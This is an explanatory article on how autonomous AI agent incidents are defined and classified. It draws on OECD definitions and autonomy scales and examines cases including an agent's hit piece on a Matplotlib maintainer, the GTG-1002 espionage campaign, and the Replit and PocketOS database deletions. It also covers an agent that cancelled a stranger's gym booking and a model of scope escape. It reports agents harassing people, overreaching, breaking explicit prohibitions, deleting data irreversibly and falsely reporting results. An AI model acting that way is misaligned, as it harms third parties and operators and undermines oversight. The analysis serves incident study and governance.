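# When AI systems act on their own in the real world: what counts as a first case and how incidents are classified

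## What an AI agent is and what counts as an incident

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps. Since 2025, companies, journalists and researchers have described a growing number of events as the first, or among the first, in which an agent took a consequential action that nobody had told it to take. These descriptions are hard to compare because some of the events happened in tests and others in ordinary use, and because the people describing them disagree about what an "incident" is and sometimes about what an "agent" is.

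### How an agent works

An AI agent can use tools as well as answer, whereas a chatbot only answers. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in the company's coding agent. The model produces either a final reply or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the software around the model runs it and adds the output to the text the model has received so far, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

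Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday at eight. The model receives the request and a list of tools it may call, such as a search engine, a calendar and a browser. It requests a search, and the software returns a list of restaurants. It then requests the calendar, which shows a meeting across town until half past seven, so it picks a restaurant near the meeting. Next, it requests that the browser fill in and submit the restaurant's form. A confirmation number comes back, the model writes that the table is booked, and the loop ends. The person chose the goal, but the model chose the steps as it went, based on what each tool returned.

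The software can pause before any tool call and wait for a person to approve or reject it. The diner may want that pause before the software submits the form with a card number, but not care about it before the search. The diner may also turn off all the pauses, and then both the search and the payment go through without anyone checking them.

The best public figures on how often people oversee what agents do come from Anthropic. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand, tell which actions were simulated, or see any human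 review further downstream. It had a fuller view of its coding agent, Claude Code, where newer users let every action through without approval in roughly 20% of sessions and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for newer users), which Anthropic takes as a sign that they had changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it.

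When Anthropic gathered those figures, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans would by default use an automated check that reviews each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. An event is therefore no longer unusual just because no human approved a particular step, since a commercial product now works that way by default.

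The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it instructions and permissions. In the example, the operator is the diner; in a test, it is whoever runs the test. The agent's scope is the set of actions and systems that the operator's instructions allow. Scope is often narrower than what the agent can technically do, since a browser that can open a restaurant's website can usually open many others. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. An agent can exceed its scope even when the sandbox works, and a badly configured sandbox can let an agent reach other systems while it appears to stay within its instructions.

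Anthropic notes that "agent" has no agreed definition and uses it to mean an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* tries to be more exact. It defines an "AI agent" as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals, and "agentic AI" as several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for longer with little supervision. The distinction matters for assigning responsibility because, when one agent hands work to another, the operator may have instructed only one of them.

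### The OECD's definitions of incident and hazard

Much later work starts from the definitions that the OECD published in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a run of events in which harm follows, "directly or indirectly", from the development or use of an AI system or from its malfunction. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

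- injury or other damage to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" takes in financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

An AI hazard is an event or state of affairs that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and so to the same four kinds of harm. The two terms differ in whether harm has happened. Perset and Aranda also define more serious categories of both hazards and incidents, up to an "AI disaster".

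A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the agent is about to pay a large deposit to the wrong restaurant and the diner stops it in time, that is a near miss. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Hazards also include standing conditions, such as features of a system's design, training or operating context. An agent with unlimited access to someone's bank account could be a hazard even when nothing happens.

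The definition of an incident is so broad that meeting it is not evidence that an AI system acted on its own. It covers deliberate misuse by people, as well as harm from developing a system before release, so events in tests can count. The term "AI system" also covers more than agents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies it to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money causes an AI incident, and so does an agent that deletes a company's records unprompted.

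### Where other bodies draw the line

The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a summary of the 2024 paper, presents the definitions as a common reference point that leaves each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. Others have used that freedom or had already made their own choice.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, sorted the main definitions into two groups. Most policy definitions, including the OECD's and the European Union's definition of a "serious incident", require actual harm. A broader group also includes events that could have caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, belongs to the broader group. Its editors' guide, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) presents alongside the OECD's wording, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which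 an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" also allows an event to enter the database before anyone has established that it happened as described. AIAAIC, another public repository, accepts events that cause or potentially cause harm, but only if they have become public. Californian law fits neither group neatly, since most of its reporting categories require harm but one, on models that deceive their developers, does not.

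Researchers are divided in the same way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, counts only harm that occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents. It notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025 and does not present its own as ideal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) keeps the OECD's distinction between hazards and incidents, but its method for tracing causes is meant for both. This seems sensible, because the same fault may produce a hazard at one time and an incident at another.

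The case for recording near misses comes largely from older industries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that the Basel II banking framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. Investigating near misses lets an organisation learn before harm occurs. But near-miss records are a poor basis for counting, because "could plausibly" has no obvious lower limit and the number of near misses on file depends heavily on who was looking and who was willing to report. For judging whether an event was the first of its kind, it seems better to keep the OECD's terms "incident" and "hazard" separate, so that a reader can see at once whether anyone suffered harm.

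*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. Security reports usually describe an attacker who exploits a weakness and an operator who is harmed. An agent that enters another company's computers doesn't fit this pattern, because that company has a security incident with an attacker to identify, while the agent's developer has a safety incident. The two may file quite different reports about the same event.

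Even people who agree on the definition of an incident can disagree on the count. Sidhu and colleagues consider it unsolved when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. *Whose Risks Count?* adopts a workable rule that treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and investigations. People can still disagree about what makes an episode continuous. If the same agent reaches three organisations in a month, one person may report three incidents and another may report one.

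### Five questions behind a claim of "first"

The statement that some event was the first autonomous action by an AI system bundles together five separate questions.

1. Who acted? The AI system may have taken the action itself, a person may have acted on its output, or the AI system may have been the target of somebody else's action.
2. Was the action authorised? This turns on the agent's scope, and on whether anyone entitled to give permission gave it.
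3. In what setting did it happen? The agent may have been undergoing a test, doing internal work for its developer, or serving a customer.
4. What was the consequence? A real party may have suffered harm, or the event may only have demonstrated that harm was possible.
5. Did anything earlier qualify?

Existing reporting forms cover only part of this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for a report, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory ones include severity, type of harm and how the AI system relates to the incident. Reporters can describe that relation as a direct cause, a contributing factor, a failure to act or an indirect link such as misuse, overreliance or human error, and can tick more than one option. The system's level of autonomy is optional. No criterion covers whether the operator had authorised the action.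 The closest criterion to setting is breadth of deployment, whose options run from a pilot project to widespread use, so a test would have to be entered as "other". A researcher therefore could not filter completed forms to find the first unauthorised action by an agent.

The same event can also be classified in several ways. Suppose the restaurant is full on Friday, and the agent cancels a stranger's reservation and takes the slot. The agent chose that step, but the diner had switched approvals off and the restaurant's website let one guest cancel another's booking, so an investigator could reasonably record both the agent as the direct cause and human error. The diner, who had asked for a table by whatever means the browser offered, might not object, but the restaurant and the stranger had not agreed to any of this. If the operator was a developer running a test who mistook the website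 for a mock-up, the event happened in a test from the developer's point of view and in the real world from the stranger's. If the staff notice within minutes and restore the booking, the event is at most a hazard. If the stranger arrives to find no table, it has at least arguably caused harm.

Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, mentions a similar real case. An assistant asked to book a gym class in August booked several weeks further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another person from the waiting list. Tuquero also reports the view of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their original instructions. Taken literally, that standard is too broad, because instructions explicitly outline almost none of the steps in an agent's loop. The diner, for example,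 never mentioned the search, the calendar or the choice of a restaurant near the meeting. These steps differ from the cancelled reservation because a fair reading of the instructions allows them, though fair readers will sometimes disagree about what instructions allow.

The question about precedence can't be answered until the other four are settled. If any action beyond an agent's scope counts, whether or not it happened in a test or caused harm, there are many earlier events to search, and a precedent will probably turn up. Far fewer events qualify if the action must be unauthorised, occur in deployment and harm a real party. Each further condition reduces the number again, and with enough conditions nearly any new event can be the first of its kind.

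## Did the AI system act, or did a person?

People who describe an AI system's action as autonomous can mean at least three different things:

- no person approved each step;
- no person chose the target or the method;
- no person set the goal.

In the restaurant booking with approvals switched off, the agent chose the restaurant and the steps autonomously, but the diner set the goal by asking for a table.

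An attacker may also choose the victim and leave the agent to find a way in. Parker (2026), in *AI That Acts Alone Doesn't Decide Alone*, compares this to a car journey in which the passenger chooses to go to Madrid and the driver makes a real decision about how to get round a closed road.

These distinctions make it harder to say who acted, which the Agent Incident Registry codes as an incident's causal role. An agent can have "acted" even if a person chose both the goal and the victim.

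### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It adopts a newer five-level scale for agents.

That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The scale ranks agents by the role left to the user.

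| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, sometimes on separate tasks | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work; asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback, request changes, pause the agent |
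| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or a consequential action | Supply passwords, approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions and works around obstacles | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than usual: a level 1 user, who directs the work closely. Whoever starts an agent can hold any of the five roles.

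Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. At level 2, when the agent finds a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides whether to skip it. At level 4, it asks for login details and otherwise ignores articles it can't open. At level 5, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle. This persistence is useful in research but less welcome when the obstacle is another person's refusal.

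The scale is meant for developers choosing a design, and it applies imperfectly to incidents. It describes how much user involvement a product calls for, which may differ from how much it got in a given incident. The "user" can be another AI agent, so a low level doesn't guarantee that a person was involved. A user makes the initial request even at level 5, so the agent doesn't set its own goal at any level. A high level also doesn't imply a powerful agent. Feng and colleagues would count an agent that can only use a calculator as highly autonomous if it ran unsupervised in the background.

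*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that lists this scale beside others, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Agents already do a lot without approval, so this claim is easier to accept if "fully autonomous" means level 5 on a strict reading, where the user can intervene only by switching the agent off.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a harm taxonomy, a set of questions for classifying entries in the AI Incident Database. One question is how autonomously the technology operated at the time of the incident. According to the database, the answer depends on whether the AI system made independent decisions and how much people oversaw it. CSET uses three levels, in the opposite order to Feng and colleagues' levels. Level 1 is for systems that operate independently, and the other two are for systems with more human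 involvement.

CSET's definition is closer to what an investigator needs because it concerns the event rather than the system's design. But the level it assigns doesn't depend on whether the input came from a person or a machine, so an agent that a thief directed to target a bank could get the same level as one that acted without anyone's direction. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped, so its annotations don't cover the cases below.

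### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a plotting library for the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of its volunteer maintainers. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a small performance improvement to Matplotlib. The proposal responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*).

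Matplotlib requires any new code to involve a person who can show that they understand the change, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. His second post on the affair, *More Things Have Happened*, adds that he had written up the issue to give beginners practice, and that doing so had taken longer than making the change himself would have.

The account belonged to an agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier that lets people run agents on their own computers. It replied with a link to a post on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and blamed his decision on insecurity. The agent had searched his coding history and looked for personal information about him online, and it presented some invented details as fact. It wrote another post about the dispute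 and later apologised.

Shambaugh then reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub's public records. His third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, describes 59 continuous hours of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning (10 to 13 February), with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours into this period.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the event a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". He knew of no earlier case of this kind of behaviour being observed outside a test. He thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to do it, but acknowledged in his second post that he didn't know this with confidence.

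Shambaugh's claim that the behaviour was misaligned depends on who acted. If the operator ordered the post, the agent did what its operator wanted, and the event was harassment by a person using a new tool. Shambaugh thinks the difference is unimportant for most people, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That seems right for potential victims, but it doesn't help decide whether the behaviour was misaligned.

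The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026), as copied in the AI Incident Database, quotes the operator's statement at length. The operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Its instructions were to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them, propose the fixes and blog often about the work.

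The operator supervised the agent lightly, usually answering its reports of comments on its proposals with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported the bad reception. Taken literally, one line of the operator's statement admits to telling the agent what to say. The line stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but it bears directly on whether a person directed the attack.

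The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the configuration file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It opens by telling the agent that it is important, then says, "Your a scientific programming God!" Under the heading "Don't stand down", it says, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." It also tells the agent to have strong opinions and support free speech. Its "only real rule" prohibits being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and ends with "Everything else is fair game." The file does not mention retaliation or attacks on critics.

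It is unclear who wrote these lines, because the file also contains an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added. Shambaugh thinks the spelling mistakes suggest a human wrote some lines, while others resemble AI writing. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack was arguably a foreseeable result of careless instructions, but the operator had much less to do with it if the agent added those lines over many sessions.

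Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI agent. He points out that the agent researched and wrote its long posts too quickly for a person to have done it by hand. The operator's own writing also looks different from the posts, including in the shape of the apostrophes. However, the operator is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours and may have wanted attention. People also sometimes pose as agents. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study which estimated that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

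The main objection is that none of this evidence includes the prompts. Daniel Feenberg argued in a reader comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing them. A reader of Shambaugh's second post suggested that the operator might have got much the same text without asking for an attack, by requesting an emotional response that argued against discrimination.

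The configuration file shows some of the agent's standing instructions, but the messages the operator sent during those 59 hours are not public, apart from the few quoted in the statement. There is good evidence that software wrote and posted the text without a person doing each step. It is probably more likely than not that the agent chose to attack Shambaugh, but this conclusion relies heavily on the operator's word. The operator gave the agent the broader goal of getting code into scientific projects.

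The case also doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' scale well. At level 5, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off, but this operator could send instructions at any time. The agent brought comments to the operator, who told it to stop asking, so the lack of human involvement came at least partly from the operator's choice rather than the agent's design.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

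In another prominent case, people clearly set the goal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

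People chose the targets, built the software that divided each attack into small tasks for Claude, and misled it about the purpose of the work. Claude then did most of the work of searching for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. At certain points, people decided whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take.

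Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Anthropic's shorter announcement puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

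People did only about 3 to 5% of the work in those examples, measured by time. The larger figure of 10 to 20% may include choosing targets and setting up the software, but Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of effort. A share of effort is also a poor measure of control, because someone who makes five decisions in a campaign can determine whom it attacks and what it steals.

Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The report gives them little to check, since it names no victims and includes no transcripts, logs or technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Several requests per second is too fast for a person to have typed each one, but the rate doesn't distinguish the model's decisions from those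 that people had already written into the surrounding software, which tracked each attack and managed the move from one phase to the next. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the speed in its announcement from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

The percentages may also overstate the AI's role. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so anything its members did by hand or with other tools would be missing from the human share. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as credentials that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results carefully, so some of the AI's "80 to 90%" was work that people had to verify or throw away. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

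Even if Claude's true share of the work was well below 80%, the division of labour would look similar. Claude took many steps without approval and worked out much of the method, while people set the goal, picked the victims and authorised the most serious steps. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the people were mostly approvers. "Autonomous" fairly describes long stretches of the work, but it is misleading for the campaign as a whole.

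### The data breach notified in Spain

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out using an AI agent. According to AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent, which used a well-known language model, looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for further weaknesses on its own, and those it found let it change personal data and view invoices.

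The AEPD cautions that it has not yet analysed its information, which comes from the organisation that suffered the breach. Its statement describes the agent as a tool that a third party appears to have used to link several phases of an attack. Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (2026) goes further, reporting that a person chose the target and started the tool.

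The case resembles GTG-1002 more than the Matplotlib one, but there is much less evidence. Anthropic could see the attackers' requests to its model, whereas a breached organisation can normally see what happened on its own systems but not what the attacker asked for or approved. The AEPD doesn't explain how the organisation recognised the intruder as an agent. Parker notes that the instructions, the permissions and the degree of human supervision at each phase haven't been published. So far, we can say only that an agent reportedly carried out some steps by itself.

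### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The best evidence is a complete transcript, with every message from a person, every tool call and every result in order. For tests, Feng and colleagues similarly propose that evaluators log each kind of help the user gives, because inspecting an agent's code doesn't show how the user and the agent interact. After an incident, a transcript can show whether anyone approved a step, who first named the target and how the goal entered the conversation. It won't show what people did elsewhere, such as editing a configuration file by hand, and it may not show why the model took one action rather than another.

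None of the three cases has a public transcript. For MJ Rathbun, no single model provider could supply a full transcript, because the operator split the work among several. For GTG-1002, Anthropic had the group's exchanges with Claude but published only its analysis of them.

The next evidence to examine is the prompt and configuration, which can show the stated goal, the standing permissions and whether anything asked for the behaviour in question. It is easier to disprove autonomy with this evidence than to prove it. A line in SOUL.md ordering retaliation against critics would have settled much of the argument, but without one, the operator could still have given that instruction later. If the agent can edit its own configuration, an investigator also needs the file's history. Shambaugh asked for that history before the operator came forward, and the operator could not say when two of the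 file's most striking lines had appeared.

Activity records, such as timestamps and request rates, are harder to rank as evidence. They don't depend on anyone's honesty, and they can show quite convincingly that software carried out the steps. But a 59-hour run is as consistent with one hostile instruction at the start as with none. These records should carry a lot of weight in deciding whether a person performed each step, but very little in deciding who chose the target or set the goal.

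An operator's testimony may be the only evidence of what that person intended or said off the record. But an operator who fears blame or wants the agent to seem impressive has a reason to exaggerate its independence, so statements that make the operator look worse deserve more weight. For example, MJ Rathbun's operator admitted repeatedly telling the agent to respond without asking, and this is more credible than the operator's denial of having ordered the attack. In the GTG-1002 case and the Spanish breach, the attackers have not testified publicly.

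The agent's own explanation afterwards is the weakest of these. A model generates such an explanation as it does any other text, from whatever is in its context at the time, which may not include a record of what led to the action. According to MJ Rathbun's configuration file, each session starts fresh and files serve as its memory. In a later comment, the agent wrote that its guidance to stop arguing with maintainers had come after the Matplotlib incident, which agrees with the operator's account. But it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance, and Shambaugh reasonably put little weight on the comment. An agent's account can still provide leads to check. MJ Rathbun published a copy of its configuration on its blog, and the copy matches the operator's version except for several missing lines at the end. The match is only modest support for that version, because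 the operator could also post to the blog.

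## Did the action go beyond what people had authorised?

An agent can choose a step by itself and still be entitled to take it. The diner's agent picked the restaurant unprompted, as the diner wanted. So once investigators have established that the agent acted, they still need to find out whether it was authorised to take that action and, if not, what kind of departure it was. Headline writers tend to skip this step and use "rogue" for harm that a person intended, for ordinary mistakes, and for cases in which an agent ignored a direct order.

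### Five cases and the tests between them

| Case | Test | In the restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person wanted the harm. | The diner tells the agent to cancel a rival's reservation. |
| Error within scope | Nobody wanted the harm, and a fair reading of the instructions allowed this kind of action. | The agent books the wrong branch of the restaurant. |
| Overreach in service of the task | The instructions didn't allow the action, but no stated rule forbade it, and it helped to complete the task. | The agent cancels a stranger's reservation to free a table. |
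| Breach of an explicit prohibition | Someone entitled to set limits had told the agent not to do it. | The diner wrote "leave other people's bookings alone", and the agent cancels one anyway. |
| Scheming | The agent hid what it was doing and pursued an end that its developers and users did not intend. | The agent steers the diner towards one restaurant for a purpose nobody gave it, and falsely reports that the others were full. |

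Whether an action counts as misuse depends on a person's intentions, not on how independently the agent acted. GTG-1002 was misuse even though Claude worked out much of the method. The attack on Shambaugh was misuse only if the operator ordered it.

Whether an action is an error or overreach depends on the kind of action, not on how badly it turned out. An agent that is asked to delete a file and deletes the wrong one has made an error. If nobody asked for a deletion, the agent has overreached, even if it deleted exactly the file it meant to. Having the password to a system does not by itself authorise an agent to use that system. Operators can authorise actions only on what they have authority over, so they cannot authorise an agent to act on a stranger's database table.

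To show a breach, an investigator needs the wording of the rule and some evidence that the model had it in the text it was working from. A rule in a company handbook that the agent never received doesn't count. Scheming requires both concealment and an unintended goal, so an agent that breaks a rule and reports it at once is not scheming. A false statement isn't enough to show scheming, since models often make false statements by mistake. An agent could also scheme without breaking any stated rule.

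Many events have several steps, which can belong to different cases. The three incidents below all come from ordinary use, and only one is easy to classify.

### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, but the agent deleted his live database.

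Lemkin had asked for help building the application, and during the freeze, changes required his approval. The agent was still technically able to alter live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but when he tried one, it worked.

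This is the clearest breach of the three, because a freeze is a broad and plain instruction. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) lists an unnamed incident in the same month in which a live database was deleted, very probably this one. Bouke codes it as a "prohibited path", attributes the deletion going through to the agent's permissions, and records that the agent continued instead of stopping.

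Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and false reports. That comes closer to scheming than anything in the other two cases. But an agent that fakes results to make its work look finished is still pursuing its assigned task, though dishonestly, and the wrong answer about the rollback could have been a mistake. No public evidence shows that the agent had another goal.

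### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

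The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the product in which developers try out changes. It found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens allowed every operation, including deletion, which Crane says he did not know. Railway required no confirmation. The volume held both live data and the backups, so the deletion erased both in nine seconds.

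When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against guessing and another against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not explicitly requested. Crane says the rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with his own project's. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so a reader who takes the second rule literally would call the deletion overreach rather than a breach. But the deletion plainly fell within the rule's purpose, and a reader who goes by that purpose would call it a breach.

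The rule against guessing fits better. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. An agent's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one suits the facts, since destroying live data would have done nothing for a staging task. If it is right, the agent both overreached by deleting a volume without being asked and made an error about what was on it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, which describes the error but makes the overreach easy to miss.

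At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping these firms, his customers, rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the deleted data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware, and extended its 48-hour delay before deletions become permanent. Some press reports, such as The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, predate the recovery and describe significant gaps in the data.

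Railway could reverse the deletion, but the agent and PocketOS could not. The recovery did not undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday, so the event still counts as an incident under the OECD's definition, rather than a hazard.

### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird, who works in AI in Melbourne, used OpenClaw, which also ran MJ Rathbun, with Claude Opus 4.6. He gave the agent its tasks through WhatsApp and had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* page dates the event to 30 April 2026. The Australian broadcaster ABC News reported it on 10 August, which may be why PBS places it in August.

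Bird first asked the agent to book classes that tended to fill up quickly. The agent reported that it could book him a place several weeks before the normal window opened. His second request was about a class later that week, for which he was fourth on the waiting list.

The exact words of the second request are not public. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the closest version, ABC's paraphrase, in which Bird asked whether it "was possible to move him to the top of the list". The agent replied that it had tested cancelling the place of the person who was first, that the cancellation had gone through, and that Bird was now third.

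Other outlets have reported this question as a firmer request. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, Bird asks the agent to move him up. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, he asks it to see whether there is a way. If Bird asked only whether a move was possible, he wanted an answer, and the agent exceeded his request by changing the list at all. If he said "move me up", he asked for a change and left the method open, though a fair reader would still take him to mean a method the gym would accept.

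No published account mentions Bird telling the agent to leave other people's places alone. The gym limited how far ahead members could book, but its software didn't enforce the limit and also let one user cancel another's place. The agent could therefore do things that neither Bird nor the gym had authorised. When Bird told it to reverse the cancellation, it replied that it had "no way to restore" the person, who would have to rejoin the list. Bird then had it write to the software provider about the flaw.

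Going by the reported wording, the AI system overreached to complete its task. Bird says he never meant to take anyone's place, but the machine-generated explanation in the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) describes the system as "misused". A search of the monitor for misuse could therefore return this case alongside real fraud.

The evidence is thin because the story rests on Bird's own account, and he has since deleted his blog post without explanation and declined a BBC interview. The story illustrates overreach well, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it as fact.

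### Four ways an attempt can end

In all three cases the agent met an obstacle or a limit and carried on. Bouke's paper, dated 1 October 2026, presents a general model of this situation and uses it to compare 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations published since January 2025.

The model treats an agent's run as a series of attempts, up to some maximum number that Bouke calls the budget. Each attempt has one of four outcomes:

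- **Approved completion.** The agent finishes the task within its scope.
- **Safe stopping.** The agent reports that it can't do the task, or hands it to a person, and takes no further action.
- **Scope escape.** The agent's action has an effect outside what the operator sanctioned, whatever the agent intended.
- **Continuation.** Nothing is settled and the agent tries again. This includes attempts to leave the scope that some barrier blocked.

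Suppose the diner will accept only one restaurant, and it is full. The agent can't complete the task within its scope. It can tell the diner so, cancel a stranger's booking, or keep reloading the page.

The first three outcomes end the run, so they compete with one another. Let *s*, *g* and *e* be the chances of completion, safe stopping and escape at each attempt, and let *h* be their sum. If these chances stay constant, the probability that the agent has escaped its scope within *K* attempts is

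(*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ].

For an impossible task, *s* is zero. If an agent has a 2% chance of escaping at each attempt and never stops by itself, the formula gives a 64% chance of escape over 50 attempts, and with enough attempts escape becomes practically certain. If the agent also has an 8% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, its overall chance of escape never exceeds 20%, however long it runs. An agent's tendency to give up can therefore matter as much as its tendency to escape.

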